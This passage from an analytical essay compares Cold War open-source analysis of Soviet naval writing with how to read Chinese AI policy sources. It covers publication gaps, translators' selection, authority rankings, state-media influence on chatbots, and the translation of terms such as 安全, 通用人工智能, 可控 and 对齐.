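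A reader of the English text would have seen only "defence" in both places. (The reverse happens with the Chinese word *anquan*, which English splits into "safety" and "security".) Noticing the difference required knowing Russian, but explaining it also required knowing Soviet institutions, including which committee commanded which missiles, and McConnell knew both.

Dismukes calls this distinction decisive for McConnell's reading, but he was speaking more than forty years later. Huckabey's summary of the 1974 study emphasizes the range of the new missile, the treatment of Jellicoe and the missing words about defeating the enemy. The two words therefore illustrate what a translation can hide, but they don't prove that CNA would have failed without Russian.

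CNA did much of its work in English because few analysts spoke Russian. The group read huge volumes of US government translations, which Dismukes calls "a good second-best". He reached valid conclusions from them and thought that anyone in his audience could have done the same. This was possible because clues such as an omitted phrase or a sudden change of opinion about a British admiral are as visible in a competent translation as in the original, provided the translator covers enough material for readers to learn the usual formula.

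People who had access to the text could still interpret it differently. The U.S. Naval Institute began publishing all 11 of Gorshkov's articles in English in January 1974, with commentaries by American admirals. Elmo Zumwalt, who had just retired as head of the US Navy, had studied Russian and was married to a Russian speaker. He agreed with McConnell that Gorshkov was explaining decisions already taken, but he thought the articles revealed a threat that America needed a stronger fleet to counter. Huckabey concludes that most of the admirals "saw what they expected or wanted to see".

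### How the Navy changed its mind

Dismukes says that secret intelligence eventually confirmed CNA's account in practically every detail, which the published articles had not done. Dismukes dates this breakthrough to 1980, while a CNA case study published in 2013 puts it in the late 1970s. Ford and Rosenberg, whose article comes from an official Navy study, describe several sources that became available between the late 1970s and the early 1980s. Most were intercepted communications, but some were people with access to senior Soviet leaders. The details were still classified when Ford and Rosenberg wrote, so outsiders have not been able to check how closely the intelligence matched CNA's account.

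Even this evidence met resistance. Thomas Brooks, who helped brief the Navy's leaders on it in 1981, remembered that "the level of disbelief was complete". He thought the Navy would never have rebuilt its strategy on the published writings alone. In November 1981 the intelligence agencies agreed that attacking shipping was a secondary task for the Soviets, and a national estimate the next year ranked it below protecting their missile submarines, defending the homeland from Western fleets and supporting the army. The Navy's public handbook on the Soviet fleet listed attacking shipping among the most important missions in 1978 but ranked it fourth out of five in the 1985 edition.

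The Navy then planned to exploit the Soviet strategy. Under the Maritime Strategy of the 1980s, American submarines and aircraft carriers would threaten the bastions early in a war to force Soviet ships to stay and defend them. The new sources also showed that the Soviets had misunderstood American strategy about as badly as the Americans had misunderstood theirs.

The delay had more than one cause. Dismukes blames the low standing of open-source analysis, and complains that for at least six years the Navy prepared to fight "the wrong enemy". But the evidence was also open to doubt. *The Evolution of the U.S. Navy's Maritime Strategy, 1977–1986* (Hattendorf, 2004), a Naval War College history that Huckabey quotes, records that everyone involved knew CNA was drawing inferences from "defective or presumptive evidence". Naval intelligence officers also objected that McConnell relied on theoretical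 writing about the future, which might not describe current plans. Some of the other evidence pointed the opposite way. Dismukes says that the Soviet navy had never held a big exercise in attacking shipping, but Huckabey reports that convoy scenarios in its worldwide exercise of 1975 revived the argument that it would attack shipping.

There was also reason to keep protecting the Atlantic even if CNA was right. Critics of the defensive reading pointed out at the time that a government can change its intentions much faster than it can build a fleet. The Soviet plan also depended partly on what the Americans did. Ford and Rosenberg note that if Western forces had stayed away from the bastions, more Soviet submarines would have been free to attack the convoys.

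Other evidence supported CNA's conclusion. By April 1974 the CIA had translated a secret Soviet article from 1968, ostensibly about the enemy's fleet, in which two naval officers wrote that missile submarines were becoming the most important thing a navy had to defend. Andrew Marshall and James Roche, who compared American and Soviet forces for the Pentagon, reached CNA's conclusion in 1977, prompted by a study of Soviet exercises. They presented it to the defence secretary, Harold Brown, and Marshall believed it influenced Brown's decisions about anti-submarine warfare. The agreement between published articles, secret articles, exercises and new missiles is much stronger evidence than McConnell's reading of Gorshkov by itself. Huckabey credits CNA with showing intelligence officers how the evidence fitted together and where to look for more.

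One success is also weak evidence of how often the method works. Dismukes lists other cases in which governments ignored correct forecasts based on published sources, but he regrets that his group never systematically tracked how its work compared with other kinds of intelligence. McConnell's later work shows why such tracking matters. In 1985 he noticed Soviet references to a coming American breakthrough in detecting submarines by means other than sound. Soviet authors often attributed their own side's plans to a foreigner, as Gorshkov had done with Jellicoe, so McConnell concluded that the Soviets themselves had made such a breakthrough in 1982, or were claiming to have made one then. The Soviets may have had some experimental successes, but no working breakthrough came before the Cold War ended.

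### Translating Soviet science

The main difficulty with scientific papers was their quantity, rather than hidden meanings. Soviet scientists published a great deal, and few Americans could read it. The United States had started to organise translation before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The American Institute of Physics had been issuing a leading Soviet physics journal in English, cover to cover, since 1955, with support from the National Science Foundation. Earlier in 1957 the government had set up the Joint Publications Research Service to translate foreign publications for federal agencies. Sputnik made the work more urgent, and in 1958 Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for more Americans to study Russian and other languages. The Joint Publications Research Service also served the naval analysts, and in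 1971 it published an English version of the Soviet navy's own book about its first worldwide exercise.

The best-known result of translating Soviet science came from a work on radio waves that the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published in Moscow in 1962. It gave a method for calculating how waves scatter from the edges of an object, and the US Air Force translated it in 1971. A few years later Denys Overholser, a radar specialist at the aircraft maker Lockheed, found the translation and used the method in a computer program that predicted how strongly an aircraft built from flat panels would show up on radar. The work led to the F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft. Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's design office, gave Ufimtsev much of the credit in his 1994 memoir *Skunk Works*, though the Soviet text contained a theory of diffraction and no aircraft design. Like Dismukes, Rich was describing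 his own organisation's success.

Lockheed's engineers could test Ufimtsev's equations by putting them into a program and comparing the predictions with measurements of a physical model. They did not have to work out why he had published or whether he spoke for the government. But his work would have misled anyone who took it as a sign of Soviet plans. The Soviet authorities had let him publish it because they saw no military value in it.

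## Finding Chinese sources and weighing who is speaking

The naval analysts at CNA could learn a lot from Gorshkov's articles partly because they knew his rank and which journal he wrote for. Chinese writing on AI comes from a much wider range of authors. Xi Jinping and the Communist Party's Central Committee discuss it in speeches and formal decisions. Ministries issue plans and regulations, committees write technical standards, and state research institutes, companies and scholars publish papers and give talks at Chinese conferences. Many of them also publish on the messaging app WeChat, and anonymous users argue about AI on Zhihu, a question-and-answer website. An assessor has to find the relevant texts, usually in translation, and work out whose views they express.

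### What the government leaves unpublished

Readers who don't know Chinese can start with zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an index of official documents with English summaries of those that haven't been translated. In late October 2026 it listed 40 documents, the earliest from 2017, but it can include only what the government has released.

Brussee (2024), in *Mitigating Missingness in Analysing Chinese Policy*, tried to measure how many policy documents go unpublished. He collected about 310,000 policy documents and related texts from more than 80 official websites. The State Council, China's cabinet, numbers its documents, so he could count the missing numbers and estimate how many documents came after the last one he found. By this measure, the State Council published 88% of its highest-level documents in 2018 but only 54.5% in 2022.

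Brussee also gathered the titles of policies mentioned in other documents and checked which ones were public. Policies on transport, farming or pensions were more likely to be available than those on strategy or on science and technology. China's national plan for science, technology and innovation for 2021–25 had not appeared when he wrote, although local governments referred to it. He attributes this mainly to technological competition with the United States. An assessor who finds no public plan for some part of AI therefore can't conclude that none exists, and a drop in the number of documents may only mean that officials are publishing less.

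Documents also disappear. About a fifth of the links that Brussee saved in 2021 no longer worked two years later. Officials had deliberately removed only about 2% of the documents, and most of the other failures came from redesigned websites or pages that wouldn't load. A dead link is weak evidence of censorship, but links fail often enough that it is worth saving copies.

### Who translates, and what they choose

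Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *China x AI Reference list*, a guide for people who mostly can't read Chinese, rely repeatedly on five English-language sources:

- CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University in Washington, translates official documents such as standards and funding guides. Its translation manager previously spent 14 years at the CIA.
- DigiChina, a project based at Stanford University, translated China's 2017 national AI plan. It also asks several scholars to interpret the same new document.
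- ChinAI is a newsletter in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese technology journalism and institute reports.
- Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, publishes surveys of Chinese safety policy and research, and translates what prominent Chinese scientists have written about AI risk.
- ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, explains regulations and hosts debates about Chinese policy.

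Each chooses texts for its own purposes. Concordia AI wants international cooperation on safety. Two of its staff appeared on Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), whose summary describes AI safety in China as "much more advanced" than people generally appreciate. That may be right, but Concordia AI's collection of translations covers about ten scientists who have written about AI risk, and a reader who read only these could easily overestimate how many of their colleagues share the concern.

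CSET (2025), in a summary of its translations, described a draft standard for generative AI as mainly an effort to block "content the Communist Party finds objectionable". Its examples included criticism of the Party's monopoly on power, but also pornography, bullying, hate speech and copyright infringement, which many Western companies also try to block. Wagner and colleagues call the finished version China's most comprehensive standard on AI safety and security. Both descriptions are defensible, but they would give readers different impressions of what Chinese regulators worry about.

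News services have the same problem. Scout, a tool run by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), finds Chinese-language reporting on technology and offers a selection in English. The headings of ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) cover four stories. Three concern American products, an American company's blocked takeover or chips under export control, and the fourth is a Chinese government plan for AI in education. American readers want to know about the first three, but a Chinese official might choose quite different stories as the season's important AI news.

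A larger study suggests that selection matters more than mistranslation. The Washington think tank CSIS runs a translation archive, Interpret: China, whose editors consider an author's affiliations, how widely others cite a text, and whether it gives the official line or a new argument. *The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)* compared 335 Chinese texts from the archive with their English versions. The choice and labelling of texts repeatedly presented China in terms of security competition and economic development, though the translations were not systematically slanted. Because CSIS chose all 335 texts, the comparison cannot show how far they differ from Chinese writing in general. Chinese authors may themselves write a great deal about security.

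### A ladder of authority

Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of China, ranked official comment by the position of whoever issued it. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) turned her ranking into a guide for journalists. The table below extends the idea to AI. In the table, TC260 is the committee that writes China's technical standards for cybersecurity and AI, and CAICT (the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology) is a state-affiliated institute that studies and tests AI.

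| Level | Example | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Party decisions and top leaders' speeches | The Central Committee's decision of July 2024 | What the leadership has agreed, usually in general terms |
| Laws and binding regulations | The 2025 rules on labelling AI-generated content | What companies must do, but not how strictly officials enforce it |
| Standards and official frameworks | TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework | Which risks officials recognise and how they expect companies to respond |
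| State institutes' reports | CAICT's AI safety report of November 2025 | What specialists close to government are finding and recommending |
| Company papers and statements | A developer's technical report on its model | What the company did, or wants others to believe it did |
| Individual scholars and online posts | Two groups' draft AI laws | The range of opinion that the authorities tolerate |

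Party documents rank highest because the leadership negotiates them. CSIS calls the report to the Party Congress, which meets every five years, arguably the most authoritative document. The report's drafters receive several thousand suggested revisions over a year, according to *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang, 2025). Leaders and their advisers argue in classified papers and in a restricted channel called *neibu* ("internal"), then publish what they have settled. A foreigner who reads only the published text will tend to see more agreement than there was.

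The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that the July 2024 decision linked AI safety to public and national security. A study guide edited by Xi and three senior advisers repeated the link. These two texts are better evidence of what the leadership thinks than scholars' essays are, though they are much less detailed.

In the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, editorials carry the most authority, followed by articles signed "commentator" and then pieces by named individuals. Specialists disagree about some levels in between. Wang treats articles by "Zhong Sheng", a pen name that sounds like "voice of China", as authoritative. Michael Swaine, whose work The China Project's guide draws on, first called them quasi-authoritative but later decided they were at best a prominent kind of non-authoritative source.

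Repetition can mislead too. When leaders adopt a new formula, officials show loyalty by repeating it word for word, so finding the same phrase in a hundred provincial speeches doesn't show that a hundred officials reached the same view independently. Wang thinks a failure to repeat the phrase is more revealing, because it may indicate resistance. He also criticises analysts who count words within one document. Many noticed that "security" appeared 91 times in the 2022 Party Congress report, up from 54 in 2017, and concluded that it had become more important than other policy areas. Wang would instead look at how a phrase arose, which leaders accepted it and where it appears in major Party documents.

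In late 2016, after Donald Trump spoke by phone with Taiwan's president, *The Guardian* reported that, according to state media, "China should plan to take Taiwan by force". The source was an editorial in the *Global Times*, a commercial newspaper that belongs to the *People's Daily* but, in Miller's view, never speaks for it. A hurried reader would have thought Beijing was threatening an invasion. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss suggested reading such early pieces more modestly, as signs of domestic pressure that the government is allowing to build. The newspaper still has some value as evidence, since the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing "Chicken Soup for the Soul"* notes that the authorities have sometimes used it to send deliberately vague signals. But anyone who wanted the government's position needed to wait a few hours or days for an official statement.

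The draft AI laws in the table could cause the same confusion. Scholars wrote both, and Wagner and colleagues stress that neither is a government draft. The legislature's 2025 plan did not include an AI law, so a headline that China was about to pass one would have been wrong.

Sources low on the ladder can still be accurate and useful. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* quotes a CAICT finding that one Chinese model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it. A leader's speech would be unlikely to include that detail. Ideas also move up the ladder. Air force theorists were writing about a "world-class air force" several years before Xi called for a "world-class military" in 2016, and Wang thinks Xi's phrase very likely came from their work. An expert's proposal may therefore be an early sign of a policy, though most proposals presumably never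 become one.

### What Chinese readers see of Western work

In 2019, Ding observed that Chinese readers knew far more about Western AI than English-language readers knew about Chinese AI. Chinese outlets translated and analysed major Western reports within a day or two. Few people abroad did the same for Chinese sources, and he thought this helped explain why Western observers were then consistently overestimating Chinese AI. His example was a Chinese-language essay by the investment writer Li Guofei, based on interviews with insiders at Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies. Li reported that the company's departments treated customer data as their own property and that "pitifully few" engineers worked solely on improving its algorithms.

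More recent evidence comes from Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, which the magazine AI Frontiers published in May. Duff collected 61 sources from mainland China that discussed four Western essays. All four essays predict AI far beyond human ability within a few years, and competition between the United States and China is central to each:

- *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, attracted only six Chinese articles.
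- *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, attracted 13, some of them a year later because Aschenbrenner's hedge fund had done well.
- *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, attracted more than 20 each.

The translation is still fast. The WeChat account AI Era summarised Amodei's essay the day after it appeared. Duff considered AI Era and another account, Synced, the best of the sources, and Ding was translating from both in 2019 under their Chinese names. Duff estimates that coverage of *AI 2027* and of Amodei's essay each reached more than a million readers.

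Of the 61 sources, 85% took no position on the essay. This is evidence that Chinese readers can learn what Western authors think about AI risk, but not that they agree. The study also shows little about the government, because only one state media outlet and one state-backed think tank took up any of the essays. Duff suggests that the ideas may reach officials through journalists and academics, but he did not trace any that had.

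Only 43% of the sources mentioned US-China competition. The share was 60% for *AI 2027* and 18% for Amodei's essay, which describes the Communist Party as a threat. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated almost all of the essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Party. A headhunting firm changed "CCP" to "large state entities", and AI Era dropped everything about China from its timeline of *AI 2027*.

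Duff thinks editors and contributors probably made these cuts themselves. The original essays are freely available in China, and some of the sources discussed the sensitive passages openly. Editors may also have believed their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, an analysis of nine items, proposed watching censorship patterns for signs of what the government thinks about AGI. This would work only if outsiders could distinguish an official instruction from an editor's caution, and they mostly can't now.

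Duff concludes that Westerners can assume the Chinese experts they meet know the main Western arguments about advanced AI, but should be slower to assume those experts know how the arguments portray China. Neither Duff nor Ding counted how many Chinese essays reach English readers, so the size of the imbalance is uncertain.

### Official English, late standards and machine translation

Wagner and colleagues warn that the English versions the Chinese government publishes of some documents sometimes differ from the Chinese in meaningful ways. Assessors who can't read Chinese can run the original through a translation program and compare the result with the official English. The program may have caused any difference, but they will know which sentence to show to someone who reads Chinese.

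Timing is often the difficulty with standards. China published two draft standards on training data for generative AI in April 2024, and CSET published its translations about 19 months later, in October and November 2025. By then the drafts were out of date, because China had issued the final versions in April 2025. Readers who knew Chinese could have read the drafts without waiting for a translation, but they could not have read the final standards, because CSET had found no public copy of either by 19 December 2025.

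Machine translation removes much of this delay and lets readers go beyond the documents that translators have selected. It is good enough to show what a text is about and whether it deserves closer attention. Wagner and colleagues note that it can't convey the political significance of a particular word. In 2013 the Party stopped describing the market's role in allocating resources as "fundamental" and began to call it "decisive". A program can translate both words correctly, but a reader who doesn't remember the earlier wording will not notice that the policy has changed. Wang quotes a complaint by two specialists in Chinese political language, David Bandurski and Chu Yang, that analysts "confuse summary and translation, even machine translation, with reading".

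Translation programs can also create differences that aren't in the Chinese. A program may translate *anquan* as "safety" in one document and "security" in another, and the English reader may see a shift in policy where the Chinese repeats the same word. Spotting omitted phrases, as Dismukes's colleagues did in translated Soviet texts, works only if the translation is consistent. Using the same English translation each time for a few important terms, and checking them against the Chinese characters, avoids the worst of the problem.

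### Chatbots as China analysts

Asking a chatbot what Chinese leaders think is quicker than finding and translating their speeches, but the answer depends partly on the text the model was trained on. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examines how much of that text comes from the Chinese state and whether it affects the answers.

Researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training models, for long passages that matched either newspaper articles scripted by the government or articles from a Party study app. They found matches in 1.64% of the documents, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was higher among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, reaching 24% for some keywords. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government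 or news websites, so a web page that appears independent to a human reader may be repeating an official script.

Next they trained Llama 2, a small open-weight model, on additional Chinese text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Unscripted articles from state-controlled media had a weaker effect in the same direction, as did ordinary Chinese web pages.

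Companies don't reveal exactly what they train their commercial models on, so Waight and colleagues tested those models indirectly. They put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into one language and removed the labels. Nine research assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose that answer about half the time, as they would by chance. GPT-4o and two Claude models showed the same pattern when another model judged the answers, and the effect was stronger in the larger model from each company.

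These results do not prove that state media caused the difference in the commercial models. People writing in Chinese might be more favourable to China even without government control, and Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their studies has other possible explanations. The models in the published tests are old, although Waight and colleagues repeated some of the tests with newer models for the paper's companion website and found the same pattern. They measured how favourable the answers were to leaders and institutions, but did not check whether the answers were correct or ask about AI policy.

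Even so, the study is a good reason not to treat a chatbot's answer in Chinese as "the Chinese view". The answer may combine a Party script, a newspaper column and a Zhihu post without identifying any of them, so the user can't judge how much authority it carries. Chatbots are more useful for finding documents and translating texts that the user supplies, because the user can then check who issued the original. Asking in English doesn't solve the problem, because models tend to draw more heavily on text in the language of the question. An English answer about Beijing's intentions is therefore likely to reflect what English-speaking writers have assumed about them.

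## Translating the terms on which judgements turn

Some of the sharpest disagreements about Chinese AI policy depend on the translation of one word. The terms below account for much of this disagreement, and readers who don't know Chinese can still search a document for the characters.

### Anquan (安全)

The two characters in 安全 mean roughly "peaceful" and "whole", and together they mean "free from danger". The State Council's national AI plan, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), uses the word in the phrases for food safety (食品安全), cybersecurity (网络安全) and national security (国家安全). English writers usually use "safety" for accidents and unintended harm and "security" for protection against an enemy, a distinction the Chinese word doesn't mark.

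In the 2017 plan, the State Council tells officials that while vigorously developing AI, they must pay great attention to the 安全 risks it may bring. 安全 can be translated as "safety" or "security". English readers will take "safety risks" to mean machines that malfunction or escape human control, and "security risks" to mean hackers, spies and threats to the Party. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) uses "safety risks" here but "secure and controllable" later, where the State Council wants applications of AI to be 安全可控, although nothing in the Chinese indicates a change of subject.

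The surrounding text is a better guide than either English word, because no single English word covers all the concerns it lists. Just before the sentence about risks, the State Council lists changes to employment, shocks to law and social ethics, invasions of privacy and challenges to international norms. (DigiChina's translation has "legal and social theories", perhaps because 伦理, ethics, looks like 理论, theory.) A later section on 安全 supervision begins with national security and state secrets, then covers jobs, ethics, misuse of data, network protection and the testing of AI products.

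Sometimes one title needs both words, as in the draft standard that CSET translated as *Cybersecurity Technology - Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, whose Chinese name contains 安全 twice. Translating 安全 as "security" can also lead readers looking for material on safety to miss a relevant passage. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese think tank's white paper contains a sentence about Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and the Asilomar Principles, AI guidelines published in 2017. According to the English version, people have long considered how to make AI "more secure and ethical". Asimov's laws are meant to stop robots harming people, so "safer" would have been the natural word.

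The same ambiguity lets people reach opposite conclusions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and political language, thought this claim should be treated with much more caution. He discussed a pledge on AI 安全 ("safety and security" in the official English version) that major Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Ten of the 17 signatories also contributed to a national standard in which the same word covers 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", the Party's official list of public virtues. Colville concluded that China probably understands the pledge's wording mainly as the standard does, with political security first.

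He was right that the word alone doesn't show that Chinese companies share Clark's fears. But he also relied on the word when he used its meaning in one document to settle its meaning in another. A company can follow the standard's rules on political content and still sign a pledge out of worry about dangerous models. The standard also covers risks such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, as CSET noted of an earlier version.

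The word next to *anquan* often narrows its meaning. After 国家 ("state" or "nation"), it usually has a political sense. Decoding China's *Security*, an entry in a glossary of Chinese political terms, describes protecting the Party's own rule as the main purpose of its national security concept. When *anquan* follows "AI" with no other qualifier, the reader has to work out its meaning from the risks the document lists under it.

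### The word for AGI (通用人工智能)

In 通用人工智能, the first two characters mean "for general use" and the other four mean "artificial intelligence". A footnote in GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* gives three English translations that translators choose between according to context: "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The choice matters because people already use general-purpose AI every day, whereas AGI usually means something that companies hope to build.

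William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET think the argument should be over. In an interview with Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat*, they said that the AI researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising in English as AGI. Their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that writers used the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

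That is good evidence about many texts, but other writers plainly mean something that already exists. In June 2024, China Electronics News (2024), a Chinese trade newspaper, reported that AI had entered the stage of 通用人工智能 "represented by large models". If the term meant "AGI", the newspaper would have been announcing that AGI had arrived. A year later CCID (2025), a state research institute, used figures for the large language model market to describe the state of the 通用人工智能 industry. Even CSET is divided, as one of its translators chose "general purpose AI" and explained in a note that Chinese writers usually mean "a broadly capable form of AI" rather than one that resembles human cognition.

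This dispute is partly about the English term "AGI". Hannas, Chang and two colleagues themselves rejected the term as ambiguous in an earlier CSET paper, *China's Advanced AI Research*, and preferred to write about broadly capable AI that functions on its own in new circumstances. *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence*, by the Chinese scholar Lu (2026), describes AGI as a "general-purpose intelligent system" that can learn, reason and adapt across fields. Under definitions this loose, a text can be about both AGI and general-purpose AI. The translation misleads mainly when an English reader takes "AGI" to mean a machine that matches people at nearly everything, but the Chinese writer meant something less capable.

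The term occurs once in the 2017 national plan, in a box of research topics, as part of the phrase 通用人工智能数学模型. Chinese has no spaces between words, so the reader has to decide what 通用 describes. The phrase could mean "mathematical models of general AI" or "general mathematical models for AI". DigiChina's translators wrote "common AI data models", which is closer to the second reading, though 数学 means "mathematical", not "data". The rest of the plan gives the second reading some support, because there 通用 describes chips, software, technical standards and computing architectures, always in the ordinary sense of serving many purposes or users.

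Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* instead treats the phrase as proof that AGI was a research goal from 2017. It also cites the plan's call for AI with strong "generalization capabilities" (强泛化能力). But in machine learning, generalisation is the ability to do well on examples that were not in the training data, and engineers want it even in a program that only recognises faces. The article also concedes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term 通用人工智能, which is hard to reconcile with the quotation it has just given. Kyle Chan, writing in High Capacity shortly before the new Five-Year Plan came out, translated the 2017 phrase as "AGI" but pointed out that it appeared only once, in passing. He thought the few official texts that used the term seemed to mean something more like general-purpose AI.

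The argument over one phrase can distract from plainer statements, whichever reading is right. In the same 2017 plan, the State Council asked for "hybrid enhanced intelligence", a combination of people and machines that would approach or exceed the human level in learning and thinking. Someone who searched only for 通用人工智能 would miss this.

### The Five-Year Plan sentence

The Chinese text of the plan for 2026–30, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*, uses the disputed term again in a section on models and algorithms. In one sentence, planners encourage work on multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied intelligence (AI that acts through a robot or other physical body) and swarm intelligence. That sentence ends with 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore paths for developing 通用人工智能". In the next, they call for general-purpose large models (通用大模型) and industry-specific models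 to be developed side by side.

ChinaTalk and Euclera have both published English versions, and they differ at the points that matter here:

| Chinese | Literal sense | ChinaTalk | Euclera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 探索 | explore | "explore" | "actively exploring" |
| 通用人工智能 | general(-purpose) AI | "Artificial General Intelligence" | "general AI" |
| 通用大模型 | general-purpose large models | "general-purpose large models" | "general-purpose large language models" |

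Euclera's translators added "actively" and "language". Adding "language" to the second sentence makes large models sound narrower than they do in Chinese, and further from the general AI in the first sentence.

In these two sentences, 通用人工智能 must refer to something beyond existing models, or at least broader than them. If it meant today's large models, as it did in China Electronics News, the planners would be telling people to look for a path to something and then, in the next sentence, to develop and deploy it. A box of science projects elsewhere in the plan also supports this reading. In Euclera's translation, one aim of brain research is to build "a brain-inspired general intelligence system".

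They don't show how capable that something would be. "General-purpose AI" still makes sense in the first sentence if the planners meant a more versatile system that combines models, agents and robots. In the second sentence, 通用 is simply the opposite of "industry-specific", so it doesn't clarify the first. The planners didn't define 通用人工智能 or put "AGI" in brackets after it, though they did add English abbreviations after the Chinese for 5G and for a type of property investment fund. The missing abbreviation is weak evidence, since they left many other terms without one.

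An earlier official use of 通用人工智能 helps a little. The Jamestown article describes measures that the city of Beijing issued in 2023 to promote it. Most concerned computing power, data and large models, but one called for exploring "new paths" (新路径) to 通用人工智能 through embodied and brain-inspired systems. The Five-Year Plan's wording is so close that the planners may well also have meant a kind of AI that large models alone might not reach.

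"AGI" is therefore a reasonable translation in the 2026 plan, as long as the reader doesn't assume an American company's definition of it. The 2026 wording can't show what the State Council meant nine years earlier. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the new plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. That claim depends on translating the same six characters differently in 2017 and 2026, which may be correct, but each translation needs its own argument. A 12-character clause can't settle whether Beijing is seriously pursuing AGI.

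### Controllable (可控) and loss of control (失控)

可控 means "can be controlled" but does not specify who is in control or what they are guarding against. Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, points out in DigiChina's *Forum* that in Chinese AI policy it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The obvious mistake is to read every promise of "controllable AI" as a sign that officials fear AI escaping human control.

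The compound 自主可控 is especially misleading in English translation. It means that China can make a product itself and that no foreign supplier can cut China off. In the Five-Year Plan, it heads a section on industrial supply chains, which deals with components, rare metals and backup sites for key industries. The Jamestown article translates it as "autonomous and controllable" when quoting Xi Jinping's April 2025 call for such AI hardware and software, so an English reader could think Xi wanted systems that act alone but stay obedient.

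自主 does mean "autonomous" in other places, as in the 2017 plan's phrase for autonomous unmanned systems. But in the same plan the State Council also wants a self-driving platform that is 我国自主的, "our country's own", and DigiChina's translators correctly wrote "indigenous".

失控 ("lose control") is the usual Chinese term for what English-speaking researchers call loss of control. It is much better evidence of concern about AI behaviour than 可控, because a model that runs entirely on Chinese chips would be 自主可控 and could still go out of control. When Xi used 失控 about AI in a speech in July 2026, Arcesati took him to mean AI systems going wrong. She also noted an essay published the day before in the Party's main theory journal, which suggests a wider idea of human control that includes people keeping their own judgement and power. On that view, people could lose control by handing too many decisions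 to a machine, even if it works perfectly.

A search for 失控 ("loss of control") will miss some texts about that danger. In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council called for more international research on 机器人异化, literally "robot alienation". 异化 is also the Chinese word for Marx's idea of alienation, in which something people have made comes to dominate them. The plan does not explain the phrase, so it may be an early reference to robots turning against their makers or only an allusion to a popular fear.

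### Alignment (对齐)

对齐 means to line things up, such as text on a page. AI researchers use it to translate "alignment", often in the phrase 价值对齐, "value alignment". The word does not specify, in either language, whose values the model should follow. An engineer could use it for training a chatbot not to deceive its users or for training it to give the Party's answer about Taiwan. An assessor would therefore learn little from counting Chinese papers on 对齐 without reading what the researchers were trying to align their models with.

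The opposite error is to conclude that officials don't care about alignment because a government document doesn't use the word. The planners don't use it in the Five-Year Plan's section on AI regulation, where they ask for risk management over a system's whole life, with monitoring, early warnings and emergency response. Officials who wanted aligned models might ask for these measures and leave the technical term to researchers, but officials might also want the measures for different reasons. Arcesati thinks it is still unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment as the international safety community understands it.

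### Inherent (内生) and derivative (衍生) risks

内生 means "arising from within". Chinese economists use it for "endogenous", and in the Five-Year Plan it describes growth that comes from inside the economy. It can also describe something to encourage, as in the Chongqing Development and Reform Commission's draft AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”“人工智能+”发展规划*, where a section heading calls for faster 内生 evolution of AI agents. 衍生 means "growing out of" something else.

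Chinese officials use the pair to classify AI risks. In DigiChina's forum, Arcesati and another contributor translate them as "inherent and secondary". "Secondary" is defensible, but it can suggest that the risks matter less, so "derivative" is safer. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* uses "derivative" in its summary of the framework from TC260, the standards committee. According to that summary, the inherent risks are faults in the technology itself, such as biased training data, models that nobody can explain, and vulnerability to attack. Application risks, such as deepfakes used for fraud, are a separate category. The derivative risks are wider effects on society and the environment, including unemployment, heavy electricity use, students' loss of creativity and, at the extreme, AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human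 control.

Most English-speaking readers would expect to find rogue AI under "inherent" (内生), but the framework puts it under "secondary" (衍生). Someone who took "secondary" to mean "minor" might skip that category. The classification also affects how to read Xi's July speech, which used both words. Arcesati sees the distinction as a hint that Xi may be concerned about safety flaws in the design of models. The framework supports her reading of 内生. But if Xi was following its categories, which seems likely but isn't certain, escape from human control belongs under 衍生.

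### Checking a conclusion against the Chinese

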